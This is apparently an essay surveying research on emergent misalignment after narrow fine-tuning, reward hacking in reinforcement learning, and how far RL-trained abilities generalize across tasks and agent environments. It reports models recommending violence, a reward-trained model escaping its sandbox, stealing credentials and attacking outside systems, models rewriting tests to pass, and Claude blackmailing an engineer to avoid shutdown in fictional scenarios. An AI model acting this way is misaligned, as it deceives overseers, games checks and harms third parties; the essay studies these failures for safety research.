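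The misalignment also spread unevenly. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers more often when the researchers asked for them in JSON (a data format) or as Python strings. The Python format increased the rate in every insecure-code model they tried, including some that had shown no misalignment on the ordinary questions. A further experiment gave a similar result with data that contained no code. The researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, which produced many 666s and 911s. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned other copies on about 15,000 of the sequences. These copies gave misaligned answers most often when the format of the question closely resembled the training data.

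The effect of distance that Hewitt and colleagues saw with mathematics problems also appears with misalignment. A disposition can affect behavior on tasks very different from the training task and still be strongest on similar ones. A developer who asks only ordinary questions may therefore find nothing wrong with a model that misbehaves when a request resembles its training data.

The experiment with the Qwen base model suggests that the cause isn't something peculiar to safety training, which teaches a model a good deal about what bad behavior looks like. Within the web-application task, base models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and those trained on secure code didn't. The rate was even higher than for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, although the exact numbers are uncertain because insecure code and misaligned answers can be hard to tell apart.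 For example, one answer was both insecure and misaligned: a script that made the user's browser display "join my cult". To reduce this problem, the researchers filtered the answers more strictly and checked by hand that most of the remaining ones contained something bad besides the insecure code.

Betley and colleagues also looked for a point in training at which a model had learned the task but had not yet changed in other ways. Versions of the instruction-tuned Qwen trained on secure and insecure code began to differ on the misalignment measures after about 40 training steps. By then they wrote noticeably different code, but their coding results kept improving as the misalignment grew. The researchers therefore doubt that stopping early would solve the problem.

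Other remedies look better. The *Nature* article reports experiments by Wang and colleagues in which at least 75% of the examples had to contain insecure code before broad misalignment appeared. A short period of further training on harmless examples also notably reduced the misalignment, even when those examples came from a different narrow domain. A small dataset can therefore largely undo a disposition that another small dataset created. This helps a developer who notices the problem, but it also means that a disposition the developer wants to keep may not survive later fine-tuning by somebody else.

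### Bird names, city names and dishes

Harmless training examples can have side effects too, so keeping out bad ones, such as insecure code, may not prevent them. In the bird-name experiment, a model trained on 208 outdated bird names began to behave as if it were the 19th century, although every request in the training data was to name a bird species. Its answers described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), they also included the claim that a woman's proper place was in the home.

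In one experiment in the same series, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use the German names of cities that used to be in Germany and are now in Poland or Czechia. The model then behaved as if it were in the Germany of the 1920s to 1940s. In another, they trained a model to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, and it began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

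In the Israeli-dishes experiment, the researchers also examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features that people can often interpret. Training had strengthened features related to Israel in general but not features related to Israeli food. At least in this case, the change inside the model was broader than the task from the start, rather than a narrow rule about food that later spread to politics.

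All the main experiments used GPT-4.1, but the team repeated some of them on open models and found similar effects. The team cannot predict which datasets will cause these effects, so a developer would not know where to look for them. For example, a company that fine-tuned a cooking assistant on Israeli recipes would have little reason to test the assistant's views on foreign policy.

The model could not have learned from the bird names that there were once 38 states. It must have learned that in pretraining, along with the current number, 50, and fine-tuning changed which of the two it gave. A developer who saw the wrong answer on a general knowledge test might conclude that narrow training had made the model forget how many states there are. To show that, the developer would have to try and fail to get the modern answer back, for example by telling the model today's date and asking again.

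### Learning to exploit rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own training examples, and some may be examples no developer would have chosen. For instance, a coding model might earn its reward by editing the tests so that they pass instead of fixing the bug, which researchers call reward hacking. This is a plausible real-world counterpart to the insecure-code dataset, because a model rewarded for cheating thousands of times is in effect being trained to do dishonest work.

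In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic finding with open models. By their account, Anthropic found that models which learned to exploit rewards in its production coding environments also became misaligned elsewhere. The open models consistently learned to cheat, but only some became more broadly misaligned.

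A larger experiment from Anthropic shows more exactly where the change stops. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's largest, on 80 production environments in which they knew a model could cheat. They called the trained model Hacker-Opus. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox (the closed system meant to contain it), stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

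Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader and no harmful action that would score well. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. Its misbehavior depended on whether the situation looked like something with a score, rather than on the subject, and occurred in both hacking and biology. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but that Anthropic could get it to do such things by adding a visible grader and a statement that it would be graded. This limit on bad behavior is very weak, because a user can remove it with a few sentences.

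Cheating does not always spread even this far. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 (which Cursor used for Composer 2), in varied coding environments with exploitable rewards. Both models learned inventive ways to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one environment it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more in some environments outside their training.

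The models that Yudelson and Ivanov rewarded for cheating did essentially no worse than before on the eight questions from the insecure-code work, and on six tests of behavior such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Yudelson and Ivanov even tried to provoke misalignment by adding a prompt that forbade cheating in the strongest terms while continuing to reward it. The models learned to ignore the prompt but did not otherwise change.

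Both of these models become broadly misaligned after supervised training on insecure code, so they are not simply immune. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models in their experiment learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, rather than a new character. The results may also differ because researchers in the earlier Anthropic work, unlike Yudelson and Ivanov, first trained their models on documents describing the exploits, which could have taught the models to see cheating as a trait of bad AI systems. Yudelson and Ivanov also admit that their training may have been too short or badly tuned.

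Astral Codex Ten suggests another reason why cheating might not spread to other behavior, based on the control experiment in which users asked for insecure code for a class. A model that treats beating the grader as the point of the exercise need not see itself as a villain. This would explain Hacker-Opus quite well but the 2025 result less well, and it is a guess made after the fact.

### When good behavior fails to spread

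If bad examples can make a model behave badly in general, perhaps a developer could also use a small, well-chosen set of good examples to give a model a reliably good character. The secure-code control doesn't help settle this because GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers before the experiment, which left nothing for training on good code to improve. A proper test needs to start with a model that misbehaves.

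In 2025 Anthropic put Claude models in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could reach its goal by doing something plainly unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop the models from doing such things. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three kinds of scenario (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

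Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then produced better examples by telling the model that wrote them to think carefully about its ethical position, and removed that instruction before training. In these examples the AI explained why it would not do the wrong thing, while in the earlier ones it had often just ignored the opportunity. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

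Training on scenarios like the test nearly eliminated misbehavior on the test but did not reduce it on a separate, broader set of automated audits. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios. It hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Narrow training had mainly made the test less useful, because the test no longer detected a problem that was still there.

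A very different dataset did better. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice and gets a thoughtful answer. The AI never has to act and has nothing at stake. Three million tokens of this data brought the rate on the original scenarios down to about 1%, while the scenario data had taken 85 million tokens to do the same. The resulting model also did best on the broader audits.

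The two datasets differed in more than their subject, so the result doesn't show that distant examples generally work better than close ones. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. When the researchers left out that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The reasoning in the answers, rather than the advice itself, seems to have carried over, and it would apply equally well to a user's dilemma and to the model's own.

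Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure happened because the model faced an unfamiliar kind of task and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. Its earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, with few examples of an AI using software tools. Consistent with this explanation, the model misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and invented stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Even adding descriptions of irrelevant software tools to ordinary safety conversations helped a little.

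OpenAI has reported good behavior spreading more easily. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models...* (2026), the company added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being to its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests. When the training conversations covered only health, the model also improved on tests of deception and reward hacking. When they excluded health and science, it still improved on health tests. These are OpenAI's own results, and the tests measure the kind of trait the company was training. They are therefore stronger evidence that a trait can carry over from one subject to another than that it holds in unfamiliar kinds of situations.

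Anthropic's experience since then has been less encouraging. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, often generalizes poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment about many training efforts, not an experimental result, but Lindsey's team investigates misbehavior in Anthropic's models and has no obvious reason to understate how well the company's training works.

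The evidence is too uneven to show that bad behavior spreads more easily than good. Researchers look for misalignment in models that started with almost none, so a few bad answers stand out. They are also more likely to publish a surprising spread than a failure to spread. Alignment training is judged more strictly, because a company wants good behavior in every situation and counts each exception as a failure. By that standard, training a model on insecure code to make it misaligned would count as a failure too, since even GPT-4.1 gave acceptable answers about half the time afterward.

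The subject of the training data seems to be a poor guide to how far a disposition will spread. In both the insecure-code work and the Claude work, the reasons given or implied in the examples affected how far it spread, as did the similarity in format between training and test. A developer who trains a model in one domain cannot assume that its dispositions will change only in that domain, or that an improvement there will carry over to others.

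### Willingness and ability

The model didn't need to learn any new skills to change its answers to the eight questions. Recommending a hitman, for example, doesn't demonstrate skill at arranging a murder. GPT-4o could already write as an evil AI when asked, which is how the researchers obtained the sinister number sequences, and fine-tuning made it do so without being asked. Wang and colleagues looked inside a model and likewise found that training on tasks such as insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on requests unrelated to code.

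Emergent misalignment is therefore weak evidence about whether a narrow environment can produce a generally capable agent. The results about birds and hitmen are all compatible with the view that narrow training limits agentic competence. The poetry-trained Llama is a little closer to a counterexample because it became more useful in general, but the three-rule program suggests that it too was using abilities it already had.

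Hacker-Opus is harder to classify because its training in the 80 environments may have changed its abilities as well as its inclinations. Breaking out of a sandbox and moving through a company's network takes agentic skill, and the model did not attack anyone before that training. It may already have had the skill but not the inclination. But the environments also gave it a lot of practice at difficult technical tasks, so it may have become both more willing and more able. To find out which happened, researchers would have to try to elicit the same attacks from the earlier version of the model.

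## Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and the base model's hidden abilities

To tell whether training made a model more able or only more willing, researchers must know what the earlier version could do. This is difficult to measure when the task is attacking a company's network. It is much easier with mathematics problems, because a computer can check the answers and researchers can run the earlier version on each problem hundreds of times. Most of the evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities therefore comes from mathematics, code and puzzles.

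### Training on a single problem

The narrowest possible environment has one task. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialised in mathematics, on a single geometry problem. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem. The model attempted each copy eight times, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 if the final answer was right and 0 otherwise.

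Afterwards the model solved 73.6% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, up from 36.0%. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, gave nearly identical scores of 73.6% and 35.9%. (These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they flatter the training a little.)

The gains went beyond geometry. On MATH500, the model's score rose from 37.1% to 89.5% on algebra questions and from 24.2% to 83.9% on number theory, but only from 39.0% to 63.4% on geometry. The model also improved on the easier of two sets of school science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%. Training on all 1,209 problems instead lowered that score to 42.2%.

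This should not have happened if, as the argument goes, a narrow environment limits what a model learns. A model trained on only one problem can earn the full reward by memorising the answer, so it does not have to get better at mathematics in general.

Training on another problem alone worked about as well, and that problem helps to explain the result. The pressure of the wind on a sail varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed, and the model has to find the speed that produces a given pressure. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The base model could nearly always do the earlier steps. In 128 attempts, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 and another 6.3% were 12.8, the slightly wrong answer that the grader accepted. So the training can't have taught the model much about solving this problem.

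The model's success rate on the sail problem approached 100% before the hundredth training step, but its scores on the mathematics tests kept rising for more than a thousand steps after that. By step 1,860, its working on the sail problem mixed correct algebra with gibberish in several languages. It had clearly overfitted but still solved 74% of MATH500, in readable English.

A good part of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. The untrained model sometimes repeated a meaningless word instead of giving a final answer, and almost any training that broke this habit would raise its score. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers and rewarded only varied output, the MATH500 score still rose to 63.4% within 20 steps, a gain nearly three quarters as large as the one from the geometry problem. They found that correcting the format also explained a large part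 of the gain from the full set of problems, although the sail problem brought a clear further improvement. They conclude that the base model already had the reasoning ability and that a little training brought it out.

### Where one problem is not enough

The same method did much less for another model. Training on one problem raised the MATH500 score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, from 40.8% to 45.8%. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, suspected that the method works only where a model is already strong. They tested this by training a Qwen base model and an instruction-tuned Llama model, each on either mathematics problems or logic puzzles. The table gives the percentage of test problems the models solved.

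| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, logic puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, logic puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| One problem | 65.2 | 0.8 | 30.3 | 0.8 |
| Full set | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |

Training on one problem worked nearly as well as training on the full set for Qwen in mathematics, but it was useless in the other three cases. Ordinary training on many problems worked in all four. The reward also mattered less where the model was strong. Random rewards raised Qwen's mathematics score to 57.5% but lowered Llama's to 26.8%.

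Another possible explanation is that Qwen had seen the mathematics test during pretraining. When given the first 60% of a MATH500 question, Qwen reproduced the rest word for word 21% of the time, which is some evidence that it had. Wu and colleagues therefore looked at puzzles about invented arithmetic operations, whose text neither model could complete. Both models were fairly good at these puzzles when allowed several attempts. Training on a single logic puzzle raised Qwen's score on them from 27.2% to 69.2% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. Memory of the test can't explain these gains, so the models' existing ability is the better explanation.

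Training failed on logic puzzles partly because neither model ever solved the puzzle chosen for training, so every group of attempts scored zero and gave the model nothing to learn from. The researchers then tried two easier puzzles, which Qwen could already solve in 5 and 1 of 16 attempts, respectively. Qwen soon mastered both and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on other types. Someone using a narrow environment to limit a model would want this result, which occurred on tasks the model was bad at to begin with.

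*Reasoning Gym*, a library of more than 100 programs that generate and grade reasoning problems, can be used to test environments that are narrow but contain more than one problem. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on one category of problem each and tested them on others. Training on algorithmic tasks, such as following a procedure step by step, raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9%, the arithmetic score from 29.6% to 45.2% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. A few scores fell slightly. For example, algebra training lowered the score on abstract visual puzzles from 6.5% to 4.2%.

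Stojanovski and colleagues take this as evidence that the training develops general reasoning skills, but the results for games suggest a simpler explanation for part of the improvement. Training on games raised the model's algebra score by 21.8 points, but raised its score on a held-out game from 0% to only 3.3%. Games are unlikely to have taught the model much more about algebra than about games. The training also gave a small reward for putting answers in the required format, and learning to do this may improve a model's scores on everything. Finding out how much of the algebra ability was new would require giving the original model more attempts at the problems.

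### Giving the base model more attempts

The usual way to do this is to measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. Researchers draw a larger number of attempts n, count the successes c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. Averaged over a test, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for a large k shows how many of the problems the model can solve at all within that budget.

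Training can raise a model's average accuracy per attempt while lowering its average chance of solving a problem in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and training raises this to 80% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. Average accuracy rises from 5% to 40%. With 100 attempts at each problem, however, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each one, while the trained model is almost certain to solve the first but never solves the second, so its average chance is about 50%.

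Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found this pattern in real models. They compared openly available models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models on mathematics, programming and problems about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up on every test and then overtook them. With 128 attempts at Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart. Even a trained model with an initial lead of nearly 30% eventually fell behind.

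Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was only guessing, since a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number. They read its working on the problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 school-level problems. On AIME, a much harder competition, the figure was five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a lucky guess would rarely pass a full set of tests.

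The researchers also found that the base model already assigned a reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as people then practised it, made a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but gave it no new ways to reason. By contrast, small models trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions could solve problems that they previously could not.

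These results are evidence against the idea that a narrow environment keeps abilities out, because many of the abilities were there before the training began. They do show a loss in one training run, where accuracy rose steadily while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell. But the model lost rare solutions in the subject it was practising, where a developer would least want a loss, and the experiment doesn't show whether it became less able at anything else.

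### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds abilities

A base model that fails in 1,000 attempts might have succeeded in 10,000, and nobody knows exactly what its pretraining contained. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided the uncertainty about pretraining by training a small model from scratch on an invented language. Its rules each replace a string of letters with a single letter. For example, dff becomes b, ae becomes c, and bc becomes a, so the model can shorten dffae to bae, then to bc, then to a. In pretraining, the model saw long chains of such steps, along with steps in the reverse direction, but always one rule at a time.

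During reinforcement learning, the model then received a long string and earned a reward if it reached the right final letter. It had only 256 tokens for each solution, so on harder problems it would run out if it applied one rule at a time. The base model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems in 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 in the two hardest levels. After training, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

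Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check each step the model wrote. At first, training made the model better at applying single rules. Later it began to combine rules, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", and it reused these combinations on other problems. The reward depended only on the final letter, so the model could also have learned invalid shortcuts, but most of the shortcuts it came to use were valid.

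A simpler method, which trains the model to imitate its own successful attempts, improved faster at first and then stalled. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method treats bad steps. Imitation copies everything in a successful attempt, including any invalid step that happened to do no harm. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, so a step that mostly appears in failures becomes less common.

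The result is consistent with the coverage condition, which requires that the starting model sometimes succeed. The training problems came only from the three easier levels, and the base model could solve half of the easiest ones given 64 attempts. The model learned to combine rules on these levels and used the same skill at levels it had never trained on.

The experiment also worked with Qwen3-4B, a much larger pretrained model. The researchers first taught it to simplify logical circuits one component at a time, using made-up names for the components so that it couldn't rely on what it already knew. After this training, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the token limit but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per circuit. It also used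 one kind of shortcut that no training problem had required, and did so correctly on seven of nine circuits.

How new this ability is depends partly on the token limit. The starting model already knew each individual step, and its near-perfect score on short circuits suggests that it might have solved many longer ones if it had been allowed to write more. In training, it learned to do several steps at once, which is a real gain but a new way of using knowledge it already had.

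### Training agents to search

Some problems can't be solved in one step, however many attempts a model gets. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up the director and then search for that person. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training on such tasks adds abilities that training on mathematics doesn't. It extends pass@k to PASS@(k, T), the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, with up to T actions in each.

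They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, by reinforcement learning on 200 questions with a search tool, and trained another copy to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt for the search questions.

| Test problems | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
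| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Two-step searches | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On the two-step questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the starting model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%). It moved ahead at around four attempts, and its lead grew with more attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do on tasks of this kind.

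The difference of four questions is too small to support that conclusion on its own. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model had missed, and missed one that the starting model had solved. If each of those six changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. In mathematics, which was not part of the training, the trained model gained three problems and lost three. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine two-step questions that the model trained by imitation missed, and missed only one that the imitation model solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

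Imitation also made the agent's behavior much more uniform. Over 64 attempts at a question, the starting model used about 40 different sequences of searches on average, the model trained by reinforcement learning about 45, and the imitating model about 15. The imitating model also failed seven two-step questions that the starting model had solved. So if a developer wanted narrow training to remove abilities, training the model to imitate a few examples might do more than reinforcement learning, at least on tasks close to the examples.

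*KARL* (2026), a report from the software company Databricks on a larger search agent, describes a bigger effect. After three rounds of reinforcement learning on writing biomedical reports, the agent's better result from two attempts beat the starting model's best from sixteen. On another search task, the trained agent could solve, at least some of the time, 37% of the questions that the starting model had failed in all sixteen attempts, even though Databricks had left those questions out of the training.

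Sixteen attempts is not many, though, since the base models in the mathematics experiments often caught up only after tens or hundreds. The starting model would probably have solved some of the questions it failed sixteen times if it had been given another sixteen attempts, even without training. The *KARL* results are good evidence that training made the agent much better in practice, but weaker evidence that the starting model lacked the ability.

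Part of this dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve every problem. If training raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.5% to 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 27% to 96%. Researchers could call that either a new ability or a better use of an old one. Zhai and colleagues describe it both ways, saying that the set of solvable problems expands because probability shifts towards strategies the model already had.

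### What the starting model has to supply

Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities may depend on the starting model. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that it does, and asks two things about a model and a task: how often the model already produces a complete solution, and whether it can carry out each of the component skills when someone tells it which one to use. The answers give three regimes:

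- Amplification: the model has the components and sometimes produces a complete solution. Reinforcement learning makes the solutions more common.
- Composition-limited: the model has the components but hardly ever puts them together. Reinforcement learning can teach it to do so, but only if it succeeds often enough by chance to earn some rewards.
- Acquisition-limited: the model lacks at least one component. Reinforcement learning then has almost nothing to reward, and the model probably needs other training first.

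Qu tested the idea with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Doing both in that order turns 41726 into 17264 and then into 47264. Qu first trained three small models on examples of one or both operations, and trained some of them on examples of the two combined as well. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning on sequences of two to four operations. The table shows their accuracy on new sequences before and after reinforcement learning.

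| Examples seen before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving the digit only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

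In the second row, all three models could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a single test sequence in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning still worked for Gemma, though it failed for the other two. According to the training records, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these rare successes were enough for it to start learning. A developer who had looked only at the test results would have concluded that the three models were equally incapable.

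The framework is less well supported on components. Some models learned to move the digit and then saw 300 combined examples, without ever practising the addition alone. They failed almost every time when asked to do only the addition, but they used it correctly in some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning raised their accuracy from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. So a model can fail a direct test of a skill that it can use as part of a complete solution. Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that measuring the components predicts anything that the rate of complete solutions doesn't. The tasks are also far simpler than real mathematics or programming, where there are many ways to divide a solution into parts.

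How rare success can be before a model fails to learn from it depends partly on luck. In the puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a run with about 35 successful groups had even odds of learning to switch tools. Near that threshold, runs usually learned to switch on all the puzzle rules or on none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine rules, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some. Two runs with the same settings could have opposite outcomes, so one failed run is poor evidence that a model can't learn something.

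The threshold also depends on how the developer groups the attempts. With 102,400 attempts in groups of four, nine of ten runs learned to switch, but with the same number in groups of 256, only one did. One success in a group is enough to teach the new action, and further successes in the same group add little.

Training on a smaller set of problems made learning more likely. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues kept the number of groups fixed, six of ten runs learned to switch if each problem appeared once, and all ten did if each appeared 32 times. Practice on a repeated problem raised the chance of succeeding on it, which produced more successes to learn from. The skill also carried over to problems outside the training set. These were tiny models in an artificial world, but the result fits what happened when Wang and colleagues trained on one problem more than a thousand times.

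### What this means for a narrow environment

Most of the apparent contradictions make sense if the experiments differed in how well the models could already do the tasks. Qwen was already good at mathematics, so training on one problem could bring out its ability across the whole subject. Because it rarely solved logic puzzles, training on one puzzle either didn't help or helped only with puzzles of the same type. The models that learned to combine rewriting rules already had the component skills and succeeded just often enough early in training to improve.

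When reinforcement learning mainly amplifies abilities the base model already has, a narrow environment hardly limits the model. A developer who trains a model on a small part of a subject it already knows should expect it to improve on the rest, and perhaps on related subjects too. Leaving dangerous problems out of the training set would be weak protection if the model can already solve them once in 50 attempts, because training on harmless problems that call for similar reasoning might make it solve the dangerous ones every time.

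The limit is more substantial when a model has the components but can't yet combine them. If the environment never rewards a particular combination, the model may keep failing at it for a long time. But the limit is easy to remove deliberately. In Qu's experiment, 100 combined examples were enough, and in the puzzle experiments, more of the same training was usually enough. The limit can also fail by accident if the model learns the same kind of combination on permitted tasks and then uses it elsewhere.

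A narrow environment limits a model in the way originally proposed only when the model is missing a component. Even then, the limit comes mainly from what the model didn't learn beforehand, which the narrow environment doesn't teach. As pretraining gets broader, fewer components will be missing, so the same environment should limit a newer model less than an older one. Whether developers can leave components out on purpose is a question about pretraining.

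A developer also can't easily tell which regime applies. The environment alone doesn't determine it, because the same training problem can bring out a great deal in one model and almost nothing in another. Sampling the starting model helps, but the successes that matter can be rare enough for a test to miss easily. Gemma, for example, solved six problems out of 2,000.

The composition-limited regime is probably the most relevant to agentic competence. A pretrained model may be able to search a codebase, edit a file, run a test and read an error message, and still fail at a job that requires fifty such actions in the right order. If it almost never completes the job, narrow training on other tasks may not change that. But if it fails because it lacks a general habit, such as checking the result of one action before choosing the next, it could learn that habit in any environment that rewards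 it.

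## Agents trained in one environment and tested in others

If an agent can learn a general habit, such as checking its results, in any environment that rewards it, then training in one environment should make it better in others. But if a narrow environment limits what the agent learns, it should improve a lot where it trained and little or not at all elsewhere. Researchers can test these predictions by scoring a model in several environments, training it by reinforcement learning in just one, and scoring it again in all of them.

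### Training in one environment at a time

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two small instruction-tuned models. They used five environments, all of which present the world as text:

- WebShop imitates an online shop, where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description.
- SearchQA asks questions that the agent answers with the help of a search engine.
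- TextCraft is a game about crafting items, based on Minecraft.
- ALFWorld is a simulated house in which the agent explores rooms and does chores.
- BabyAI is a grid world in which the agent carries out simple instructions.

The table shows the 7B model's scores out of 100, averaged over eight attempts at each task.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
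| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the 7B model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in each of the others. The 3B model gained 50.7 and 3.3 points, respectively. Both models therefore improved more than ten times as much inside the training environment as outside it, which is roughly what someone hoping to limit an agent would want.

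The average change outside the training environment is small, but results varied widely. Across both models, scores rose in 28 of the 40 combinations of a training environment and a different test environment, and fell in the other 12. On average, training in a different environment raised the 7B model's score by about 11 points in BabyAI, made no difference in SearchQA, and lowered it slightly in ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues think transfer to ALFWorld is hard partly because it responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", which gives the agent no clue how to correct the command.

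The largest gain came from a shared skill, searching. Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points. In an example that Xi and colleagues examined, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and then chose an irrelevant product, while the model trained in SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right one. But the same training cut its ALFWorld score from 26.6 to 16.8, and a model trained in ALFWorld did not learn to search well, sending nearly identical queries after its first one failed.

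The agents showed little sign of having learned to check their work. Xi and colleagues had another model sort the trained agents' failures into types. In every environment, more than 10% of the failures were "confirmation bias", in which the agent was too sure of its answer to verify it.

Within a single environment, the agents generalized well to harder tasks. Training the 7B model only on WebShop's easier tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. A developer who leaves the hardest tasks out of a training environment should therefore not expect the agent to fail at them.

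### Losses outside the training environment

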